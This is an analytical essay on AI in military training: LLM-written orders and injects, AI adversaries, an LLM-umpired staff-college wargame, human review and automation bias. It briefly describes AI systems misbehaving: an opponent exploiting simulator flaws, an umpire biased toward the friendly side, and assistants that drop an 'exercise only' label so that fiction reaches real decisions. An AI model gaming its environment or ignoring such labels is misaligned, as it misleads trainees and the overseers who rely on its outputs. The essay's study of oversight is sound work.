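Hans and colleagues conclude that the proof of concept demonstrates feasibility and accuracy, but they had no experts score the text and did not measure time saved. They used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the division of labour between people and software is probably the more lasting contribution.

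### An error that nobody has to catch

Green blocks are safe only if the blocks before them are accurate. In the proof of concept, the green section used the unit positions from the orange block, along with each unit's purpose and the map. If a reviewer missed a misplaced division, the software would repeat the mistake in authoritative-sounding military prose, without anyone being required to read it before the students did.

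Small errors also add up. If an order depends on eight blocks, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, all eight will be right only 66 per cent of the time. If reviewers caught half the errors in every block, that would rise to 82 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why checking the difficult blocks does not guarantee a sound order.

The orchestrator's ability to go back helps more with contradictions than with omissions. An order that never mentions a river crossing can still be consistent, and the omission would show up only when someone compared the order with the learning objectives.

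The colours mainly reflect how difficult a block is for software to produce, not how much damage a mistake would do. A section that is easy to write can still determine what a whole class practises for a week. A planner could therefore check the finished order against the learning objectives to confirm that it requires each task. This would take far less time than verifying every block, and it would catch a missing task wherever the error began.

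Fully automatic blocks can also produce inconsistent output from one run to the next. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military materials would benefit from summaries. When they repeated the conversation on another day, it added field exercises and after-action reviews to its suggestions for no apparent reason. Copilot still summarised a handbook and a mission report well, but a school that has tested a fully automatic block once would need to keep checking samples of its output.

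### Opponents that win and opponents that train

Staff can read a machine-written order before an exercise, but a machine-played enemy chooses its moves during the fight. Much of the human control therefore has to come from choosing the right opponent beforehand.

The strongest opponent is often the wrong one to train against. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials of 2019 and 2020, AI programs fought simulated air combat. The trials prompted the British company BAE Systems to ask whether software could replace the human pilots who play the enemy in training. According to the company's *Could we create an AI-driven tactics engine* (2025), such software would have to behave in ways that trainees and instructors find credible, learn new tactics quickly and run on modest computers.

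Researchers working with the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory had seven AI pilots of uneven ability and saw that the unevenness could be useful. Aptima's *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot* explains that trainees who lose every fight don't learn well, while those who win too easily may not improve, and poor tactics can get them killed in a real fight. The researchers scored the AI pilots and recorded what each did well and badly. They proposed an "automated librarian" that would pick the best one for a given trainee and scenario, much as a tennis player might look for a partner who is good at the shots the player needs to practise.

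NATO gave the idea an award in 2020, and the laboratory gave Aptima, the company overseeing the work, a follow-on contract to build the system. Aptima's *System to smartly match AI adversaries to pilot trainees* describes an opponent that is neither too difficult nor too easy. The award was for a concept, so it doesn't show that pilots learn more from matched opponents. The approach does give an instructor a natural role, since they could approve the librarian's choice before take-off without following every turn of the fight.

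An opponent of the right difficulty can still cause negative training. Suppose an AI pilot always breaks left after firing because that worked best in the simulator. Trainees learn to expect the left turn and start to win, but the same habit could get them shot down by a real pilot who breaks right. Software that learns by trial and error may also exploit a flaw in the simulator, such as an aircraft that can turn more tightly than the real one, and trainees would then practise defending against a manoeuvre no enemy can perform.

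Winning more often in the simulator is weak evidence of learning. Minier and Lozé (2026), in *Optimising Skill Acquisition in Military Aviation*, argue that pilot training must balance challenge, realism and adaptability so that what pilots learn transfers to combat. One fairly simple test would be to put trainees against an unfamiliar opponent, preferably a human, and see whether they still do better than before.

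Johansson and Riihonen point out that real adversaries don't always act logically, so a language model's unexpected moves could be good practice for confusing situations. Instructors have to separate foolish enemy moves, such as attacking at the wrong place, from impossible ones, such as driving tanks across a lake. A headquarters should be able to cope with foolish moves, but it learns nothing useful from impossible ones.

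### Students who corrected the umpire

The staff college's AI-assisted wargame of 12 November 2025 included an error that could have caused negative training. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, written by two instructors and four students and published in Small Wars Journal, describes the game. Two groups of 16 officers planned an operation to restore access to contested seas in the Indo-Pacific. On each turn they entered their units' tasks, purposes and locations in a spreadsheet. An AI agent then decided what happened and returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, new positions, fuel and intelligence.

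The agent underestimated how many missiles a well-armed enemy could fire at once, so the officers raised the enemy's lethality. If they had accepted the agent's result, they could have learned to send ships into waters where a real enemy would probably sink them. The officers also stopped supply bases from moving without orders, and restated the situation to the agent when the conversation outgrew its memory. Earlier versions of the game had sometimes favoured the friendly side more than the organisers found acceptable.

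On the sixth turn, the software also identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the officers planning supplies had missed. This is a good example of useful help because the officers could check the fuel figures themselves.

The officers could correct the missile estimate because the organisers had given them tables of hit and kill probabilities. They checked each result in a 60-to-90-second huddle, which is long enough to question a surprising number but not to read a thousand words closely. They were also students correcting the umpire of a game they were playing. Their correction made the enemy more dangerous, but a losing group might be tempted to make the enemy less dangerous. Having an instructor approve changes to the probabilities would be safer.

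The college reported nine turns with AI, against about two without it, but it is unclear how the nine were counted. The organisers say that the two groups completed them "in total" in under three hours, and describe this as a fivefold increase. That is about right if each group played nine turns, or if both shared one game. If nine is the sum of two separate games, each group played four or five turns, and the increase is little more than double. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) gives an average of about 20 minutes a turn, so nine consecutive turns would take about three hours. This fits the first two readings, but it doesn't settle the question.

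Other claims are weaker. The organisers equate the nine turns with 900 ordinary ones because the agent ran hundreds of random variations within each turn. But the officers did not make new decisions in each variation, so for training purposes they still played nine turns. The organisers also report that students using AI identified 40 per cent more risks and branches (alternative ways a plan might develop), but do not say who did the counting or whether the extra risks were important. Senior observers thought the plans were comparable to those of an experienced headquarters, which is encouraging, but nobody tested whether the students could plan better afterwards without the agent.

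Language models can also play the friendly side. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes how the college used one as the students' higher headquarters in a large-scale combat exercise. Students may find mistakes in this role especially hard to spot, because they are supposed to question what the enemy appears to be doing but normally carry out their superiors' orders. They could therefore absorb a doctrinal error without suspecting it.

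The Army War College, which teaches senior officers, has used AI to support a human umpire in a game. The game followed the nineteenth-century Prussian tradition of free adjudication, in which an experienced umpire decides outcomes without rigid rules. War Room, the college's online journal, reports that AI helped the team build detailed responses to the students' moves. The students could concentrate on their plans instead of learning artificial game rules, and the participating faculty considered the game a success.

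### GenWar

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre that does much of its work for the U.S. military, has built a larger set of tools called GenWar. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) describes the aim as automating much of the work of designing, setting up and running wargames. In a later announcement, Johns Hopkins APL (2025) described two main tools and an experimental programme, GenWar X.

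GenWar TTX is for tabletop exercises, in which leaders talk through a crisis. AI agents act as advisers or enemy leaders, and human players can question them. The team hopes to run hundreds of games in a few days and look for patterns. But if an AI version of an enemy leader backs down in 80 of 100 games, this shows how the model tends to behave in that role, and the real leader may behave differently.

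In GenWar Sim, a player describes a move in ordinary words, and the software translates it into instructions for AFSIM, an established simulation framework whose physics-based models calculate what happens. At the staff college, by contrast, the AI agent itself decided the outcome of each turn with the help of probability tables. APL's design should make it easier to trace why a ship sank. But the software may mistranslate a move, and the result would then be misleading even if the simulation is accurate. Players therefore need to see how the software interpreted their words before the simulation runs.

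APL promises that the tools will amplify expert judgement, not replace it, but its announcement gives no measured results. The tools are mainly for analysts and senior decision-makers, so even good results would not show that they train junior officers well. According to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools*, the laboratory is now developing versions for classified work and trying to guard against invented content.

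### When a fictional attack looks real

On 9 November 1979, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) displayed a massive Soviet missile attack that was not happening. NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow moved into the live warning system's display. NORAD's commander later admitted that investigators could not reproduce exactly how this had happened. Press reports at the time blamed an operator who had loaded a training tape by mistake, an account that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

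The false attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and the bomber force's headquarters. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, President Carter's national security adviser was about a minute from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches.

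The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the false alarm more fully to the president in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officers at other headquarters had noticed that the warning did not fit the rest of their information. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches. In less than six minutes, the officers had established that the warning was false.

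Brown credited the outcome to a design that let human judgement override computer mistakes. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist whom the National Security Archive cites, argues that the outcome could have been worse during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time.

Human judgement worked in 1979 because the officers had independent evidence. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor while radars track the missile itself. Some of these sensors sent data straight to every major command post as well as through NORAD. In June 1980, after a faulty chip had caused more false warnings, the bomber force instructed its duty officers to compare NORAD's warning with the data directly from the sensors before alerting crews, under most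 conditions. Previously, a duty officer had to alert crews at any sign of attack.

NORAD also tried to keep simulated data out of the live system. Brown immediately banned staff from connecting the test computer without advance coordination and warning, but the ban worked only if staff followed it. NORAD then built a separate site in Colorado Springs for developing and testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

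Complete separation is harder for modern exercises, because trainees need to practise on the systems they will use in war. In Operation Sluss-Tiller, staff put fictional enemy activity on a map display in a command system that the Army also uses outside training. They have also used AI to write mock Washington Post articles. Both practices make the exercise more realistic, and Corson and Kuemmerlein report no leak from either. But a fictional article under a real newspaper's name could mislead people if it circulated without its exercise label.

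Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which AI spreads such an error. One assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. The exercise label disappears along the way. An officer then sees three reports that seem to confirm one another, although all three come from the same invented event. The officer would be in a worse position than the duty officers of 1979, who had radars and satellites to consult. The officer's approval would be a safeguard only if the officer also checked whether the strike had happened.

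The article proposes that simulated data carry a record of its origin through every summary, export and transfer between allies. If a training agent needs access to a real system for an exercise, the permission should specify the effects the agent is allowed to have, who is responsible and when the access ends. The receiving systems would have to enforce these limits, because a model can fail to follow or retain an "exercise only" instruction.

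Exercise directors could test the arrangement by removing a label, replaying an old briefing or sending a simulated order towards a protected live system. They would record what the system blocked, what reached a person and how quickly the staff regained control. The controls could apply mainly to what leaves the exercise, so that the staff could make the fictional enemy as convincing as they liked. This could reassure any commanders who worry that more controls will make exercises slow and artificial.

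## When human control is real and when it is nominal

Human control is meaningful only when the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and when others can hold that person responsible for it. If any of these is missing, control is nominal, and although the procedure still requires a signature, the outcome would probably be much the same without it. For example, a controller who must approve 300 machine-written injects in a shift is formally in the loop for every one of them, even if by the fiftieth the controller is approving them without review.

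### An idea from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners, scholars and diplomats adopted the principle that people, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes the wording from the campaign group Article 36 and points out that the principle won wide support while policy-makers and engineers still lacked a detailed theory of what it required.

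Governments have not settled the matter either. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and left open whether it would be legally binding. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit any autonomous weapon that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

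Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being present in the loop is not enough for real control. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may have only enough information to press a button when a light comes on. Even someone with real influence may misunderstand what the machine can do.

A person can have real control over an automated system without operating it directly. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the best angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still watch closely and remain responsible. Similarly, an instructor can control an automated enemy by setting limits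 on it beforehand, if the instructor understands what the enemy will do within those limits.

### Two conditions, restated for training

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so that it would behave differently if either were different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake. It relied on the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow.

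For an exercise controller, the relevant reasons are mostly the training objectives. Suppose the exercise director wants a headquarters to practise rationing fuel, and the software has scheduled the loss of a supply ship for Tuesday. On Monday the staff miscalculate and run short of fuel anyway. The exercise is tracking the director's reasons if the software cancels the loss, or if a controller notices that it is now pointless and has time to cancel it. If the ship sinks on Tuesday regardless, the software is following its timetable rather than the director's reasons.

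An instructor can apply the same condition to grades. Grading software might have learned to associate quick decisions with good crews because most of the good crews in its examples decided quickly. It would then mark down a crew for waiting, even if the crew had a sound reason. The instructor could test for this by changing one fact in a recorded case and having the software grade it again. The grade should change if the fact matters to the objective, and otherwise stay the same.

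On this account, a system can be under control if it follows the exercise director's reasons rather than those of the controller on the night shift. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and so is an instructor who uses accurate software to humiliate a trainee. Meaningful control allows such abuse to be attributed to someone, but it does not prevent it.

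Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. This understanding can precede the event. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink before driving. A chief controller who accepts a staffing plan that leaves no time to read the injects could likewise be responsible for the ones nobody read.

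Tracing fails if the knowledge and the sense of responsibility belong to different people. For example, engineers may know that their model confuses directions on a map, as the models tested by Hans and colleagues did, but assume that controllers will check every location. The controllers may accept that checking is their job but believe that the model reads maps well, so they mainly check the wording. Everyone has acted in good faith, but no one both knows about the weakness and feels responsible for dealing with it.

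Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. A training school might ask a vendor for a list of known faults and an hour with the software before the exercise, while the school can still refuse to use the software. Annett and Giordano add that passive monitoring is not enough, and that the human operator must be able to understand, challenge and override what the machine produces.

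### How review turns into approval

Few reviewers decide to stop reviewing, but several pressures push them towards it, and a controller on a long exercise can expect to face all of them.

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, can lead to errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, the controller approves an inject that puts a field hospital on the enemy's side of the river, even though the correct map is on the desk. In an error of omission, the software drafts no casualty reports after an air raid, so the controller does not notice that there should be some. Reviewing drafts one at a time gives almost no protection against omissions.

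Controllers' attention also fades. Cowen and Williams list the conditions that encourage complacency: long periods of stable operation with few critical decisions, monotony, fatigue and boredom. Reliable software creates most of these conditions. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An upgrade that halves the number of faulty injects could therefore also reduce the share of the remaining faults that controllers catch.

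Controllers who no longer write the injects may lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A controller who wrote the inject that destroys a bridge on day two will probably remember it on day four, but one who approved it among 80 other drafts may forget it and then accept a convoy that drives across the bridge.

Overload makes this worse, because it leaves little time to look back at earlier messages. Controllers also face a less visible pressure to approve. Holding back an inject may keep a hundred people waiting, and everyone knows who caused the delay, while letting a weak one through usually has no consequences that day. Psychologists have found that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, so leaving the machine's draft alone can feel safer than changing it.

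### How often people accept wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on advice with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most of these ten rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

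People with a little knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. Their probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants also changed their answers more often in harder rounds. If the same pattern holds for exercise staff, a short introduction to a new tool could make them trust it more, and further experience could then make them trust it less. However, the experiment compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned.

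Changing an answer is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because some of the changes were corrections. The participants also did little better than chance, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right when guessing would have given 2.5. They therefore had little reason to prefer their own answers to a trained adviser's.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) counted mistakes. They gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison below uses only the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The middle two rows cover all cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

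| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all contradictions | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all contradictions | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets made less than half as many errors of the kind that worries armed forces. This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain it, though they concede they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with. The estimates in the last row adjust for that, but not for other differences between West Point cadets and the public. The public sample also dates from 2022 and the cadets' answers from 2025, and young people in general became more used to AI in between. Neither group had the chance to make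 an error of omission.

Both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Some of this may be confidence in a first answer rather than distrust of AI, but rejecting right advice can still be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. An instructor who overrules a sound automated grade makes a much smaller mistake of the same type.

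Medical studies are less reassuring about expert reviewers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside an AI's suggested category. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When it was wrong, the rate of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers. Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong.

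Part of the problem may have little to do with machines. The same paper describes an earlier study in which Gaube and colleagues gave people human-written advice, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. A controller may review a respected colleague's drafts almost as uncritically as drafts written by software.

Experts did better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study in which participants estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a sample before they saw the AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold 67 times, correcting their own mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. The reported rate of automation bias is about 7 per cent, but that is a share of all assessments, including the many where the AI was right or agreed with the expert. The rate must be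 higher among cases where an expert was correct and received wrong advice. Time pressure left the frequency at about 7 per cent but appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the result and earn more by finishing quickly. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker evidence or none, which is somewhat reassuring. The mammogram experiment is an important exception, since its participants were radiologists doing a radiologist's task.

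These figures leave a very wide range for the share of machine errors that a military reviewer would catch. The cadets resisted wrong advice more than nine times out of ten, but only when they had already chosen the right answer unaided. The inexperienced radiologists resisted it about one time in five. A school cannot tell from the literature where its own instructors would fall in this range.

### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

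Ben Green of the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee governments' algorithms. He found that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty and controversial algorithms look legitimate without fixing their problems. Green told the Financial Times that part of the difficulty is that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (quoted in Ford School, 2025).

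The second flaw is the more original point, and it applies readily to training. Suppose a school is considering a grading tool that makes serious mistakes on one essay in ten. Several instructors object, and the school replies that an instructor will approve every grade. The objection then loses its force, because the tool now only "recommends". If the instructors catch few of the mistakes, the promise of review has helped the school to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, raises the same concern about current American rules for AI in government.

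One reasonable reply is that the evidence on incapable overseers comes largely from amateurs doing unfamiliar tasks. The survey of explainable-AI studies supports this reply, but the radiologists' results count against it. Another reply is that armed forces have unusual power over their users. Kahn shares Green's distrust of the human in the loop as a safeguard, which she says creates a false sense of security, but she thinks militaries can do better than most organisations because they can train people rigorously, test equipment with them and write doctrine for its use. The cadets' results are consistent with this view but do not establish it. Armed forces also have to do the training and testing, and there is no published test of the reviewers for any of the training tools described earlier.

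A third reply is that trainees need someone who can explain and correct a grade, however accurate the software is. That is true, but it does not justify claiming that the instructor's approval makes each grade accurate.

Green's argument is strongest against a rule that merely requires a person to approve, and much weaker against an organisation that has measured how many errors its reviewers catch and has rejected the software when they caught too few. He wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. Producing that evidence would be a modest burden for a military school, which already has instructors, trainees and recorded exercises to test with.

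### Six hundred injects in ten hours

A plan can easily rule out real review before anyone makes a mistake. In a hypothetical exercise, two controllers work a ten-hour shift for which software drafts 600 injects. Together they have 1,200 minutes, or two minutes per inject, and less once they take time for meals, the morning meeting and phone calls.

A controller has two minutes to open the draft, read it, remember or look up the facts it depends on, check the draft against them, and make and record a decision. Reading a 200-word message properly takes about a minute. The remaining minute is enough to notice that a ship's captain sounds wrong, but seldom enough to look up where the scenario last placed the ship.

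Controllers have to correct rejected injects in the same time they have for reading. If a rejected inject takes ten minutes to rewrite, 30 rejections take 300 minutes, and the average time left for each reading falls from two minutes to one and a half. Controllers who find more faults therefore have to check less carefully for others. A conscientious controller will feel pressure to approve injects even if no superior mentions it.

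If a proper check takes four minutes, two controllers can check only half of the 600 draft injects in a shift. The shift therefore needs four controllers, a limit of 300 injects, or an explicit decision to release half of them unchecked. Keeping two controllers and 600 drafts means releasing half unchecked without specifying which ones.

### When review adds as many errors as it removes

Time is only part of the calculation, because reviewers also introduce mistakes. Let *e* be the share of machine outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides and makes worse. The share of wrong outputs after review is:

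remaining error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the number of errors the reviewer missed, and the second is the number the reviewer added. Suppose 5 per cent of the 600 injects are faulty, which is 30 of them. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of these corrects 12 and misses 18. If the same reviewer also introduces errors into 2 per cent of the 570 sound injects, that adds about 11. After 20 hours of review, the trainees receive about 29 faulty injects instead of 30.

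| Machine error (*e*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Wrongful overrides (*f*) | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No review | No review | 5.0% |
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 80% | 2% | 2.2% |

Raising the catch rate to 80 per cent brings a real improvement. So does reducing wrongful overrides to one in 200, even if the reviewer still misses most faults. Armed forces tend to think of reviewers only as people who catch faults, but the experiment with the cadets suggests that the rejection of good advice deserves as much attention.

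In the last row, the software is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, and a fairly good reviewer more than doubles the error. Review reduces the total error only if *c* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*. With 5 per cent machine error and 2 per cent wrongful overrides, the reviewer has to catch more than 38 per cent of the faults. With 1 per cent machine error and the same override rate, the threshold is 198 per cent, which is impossible. As software improves, an unchanged review process can start to add more errors than it removes.

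The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong in training. A controller who replaces one good inject with another wastes ten minutes but harms nobody, so *f* adds nothing to the error, and catching 40 per cent of the faults reduces it to 3 per cent. A reviewer may also catch mainly the serious faults, such as an inject that would send a real ambulance to a fictional casualty, and catching one of those could justify the whole shift. The formula fits better for pass-or-fail grades, where overriding a correct answer always produces a wrong one.

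### Ways to make review work

One defence against being led by a machine is to judge before seeing its answer. According to Kahn and colleagues, research on reducing automation bias favours designs that make people engage critically and verify the output independently, and an instructor who grades an essay before opening the recommendation does both. Participants in the aircraft and pathology experiments also judged first, yet some still gave up correct answers. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the machine's answer first, so neither shows how much judging first helps. Committing to an answer may also make people more reluctant to accept a correction, which could partly explain why both groups rejected so much correct advice.

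An instructor who grades everything unaided saves no time, so judging before seeing the software's output makes most sense for a sample, or for grades that could end someone's career. This is harder with injects, because the controller is reviewing the draft itself. Even so, before opening the software's proposal, the controller can write down in one line what the next event has to achieve.

Requiring reasons can backfire if only overrides need them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Many approval forms add such effort by requiring a written justification for an override but only a single click for an acceptance. A better form would make both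 equally easy and ask for reasons on a random tenth of the approvals. In the 600-inject shift, 60 short reasons at a minute each would take one of the 20 controller-hours. The school would have to test whether giving reasons improves the decisions or only produces plausible justifications.

Planted errors are the most direct way to find out what reviewers catch. The mammogram experiment used them this way, with alarming results. There is less evidence that they also keep reviewers alert. Cowen and Williams recommend regular practice with simulated critical events to maintain alertness, but they offer no test data.

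A useful measurement needs many planted errors. If a controller catches 8 out of 20, the catch rate is 40 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 64 per cent. With 40 out of 100, the range narrows to about 30 to 50 per cent. At two minutes each, 100 errors would take up a sixth of the shift, so it is more practical to spread them over several exercises. The planted errors should resemble those the software makes, and a safeguard must stop any that the controller misses before trainees see them. Otherwise the test would itself cause negative training.

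Displays of disagreement or confidence are easy to add but have a poor record. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people an AI's confidence or an explanation, and disagreement within simulated panels like Athena's has not yet been shown to mean anything. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration, and in ordinary life it would be, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to whether a recommendation was right. A confidence figure will influence careful people in particular, so a school should check that outputs marked 90 per cent certain are right about nine times in ten.

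Sampling by risk gives the lowest error in our calculation, but there is almost no direct evidence for it. Annett and Giordano propose something similar, with mandatory human checkpoints once a situation passes a defined threshold, but have not tested it. If the two controllers in the earlier example spent four minutes on each inject instead of two, they could check only 300 of the 600. Assuming the extra time raised their catch rate from 40 to 80 per cent, checking 300 at random would leave an error of about 4.0 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent from skimming all 600. If they selected the 300 by risk and included 24 of the 30 faulty injects, the error would fall to about 2.7 per cent. Giving all 600 four minutes each would leave slightly more, 2.9 per cent, because the controllers would wrongly override more sound injects.

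What counts as risky should depend on the damage a fault could do as well as on how likely the software is to make one. Injects that touch a real system, teach a tactic or decide whether a trainee passes belong in the checked half, but routine weather reports do not. The school also has to admit that nobody is in the loop for the unchecked half. Checking a small random sample of those injects would show whether the sorting was sound.

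Recording overrides takes little effort if the software does it automatically, and Annett and Giordano include auditable decision logs in their proposal. These logs make it possible to evaluate the other remedies, though not to catch errors, and they need to include what the machine proposed, what the reviewer changed and how long the reviewer had the item open. If a log shows that a controller approved 40 injects in four minutes, that is enough to conclude that the control was nominal.

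### What an override rate can show

Once a system keeps such records, someone will calculate the percentage of outputs that reviewers overrode. A vendor may cite a low percentage as proof that the software is good, and a commander may cite it as proof that staff are reviewing sensibly. The override rate alone supports neither conclusion, because it equals *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, and very different values of *e*, *c* and *f* can produce the same rate.

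In each shift below, the controllers override 12 of 600 injects, or 2 per cent. The last column assumes that a wrongful override turns a sound inject into a faulty one.

| Shift | Faulty drafts | Faults caught | Sound drafts overridden | Faulty injects reaching trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful review | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad software, inattentive review | 120 | 12 | 0 | 108 |
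| Fair software, overrides at random | 30 | 1 | 11 | 40 |

A high rate is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the software is poor and the controllers are alert, or that the software is good and the controllers dislike it. A falling rate could mean that the developers have fixed the faults or that the controllers have grown tired. Both tend to happen over the same months, so the trend is also hard to interpret.

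To tell these cases apart, the school needs a second person to reread a sample of the approved injects, with plenty of time and without knowing who approved them. A sample of 60 approvals from the second shift would contain about 11 faulty ones, enough to reveal the problem within hours. A sample of the same size from the third would contain about three, and rereading the 12 overrides would show that 11 of the original drafts had been fine. The first shift's sample would contain none, but the second reader still could not conclude that the software was faultless, because 60 clean injects are compatible with a fault rate of nearly 5 per cent.

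## What automation does to the trainee's own judgement

An experienced controller can spot faulty machine-written injects largely because she spent years writing injects herself. Her successor may have only approved them, and so may be less able to spot the faults. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks.

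Bainbridge described designers who think operators are unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators therefore take control when conditions are abnormal and the job needs more skill than usual, but they have had less practice than people who ran the plant by hand. Manual skills and the ability to recall the right knowledge quickly both fade without use, and people only learn which knowledge works by using it and seeing the result.

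Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills they had learned before automation, which later generations would lack. A trial with today's instructors could therefore make a system look safer than it will be in ten years. She thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators almost never get to practise on the job. If so, automation may not make training cheaper, as armed forces hope it will.

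She recommended short, regular spells of manual control, or simulator practice where manual control was impractical. If software also does the work in the simulator, trainees may miss the practice that was supposed to make up for automation elsewhere.

### Why better practice can mean less learning

Suppose a lieutenant has to plan a river crossing. Without help, he recalls what a crossing needs, thinks of two or three sites, picks one, finds that its far bank is too steep, and starts again. If a language model supplies a good plan in ten seconds, he only has to decide whether it looks reasonable. The plan may be better than one he would have made himself, but he has not practised recalling, choosing and correcting.

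Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing mental work to a tool. It can be sensible on operations, where a lieutenant's plan matters more than how he arrived at it. In training, the plan is discarded, and only what he has learned is useful later. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, warn that conditions which improve performance during practice can make people worse at remembering a skill or using it elsewhere. Practice scores are therefore a poor guide to learning, especially when they measure the lieutenant and the software together.

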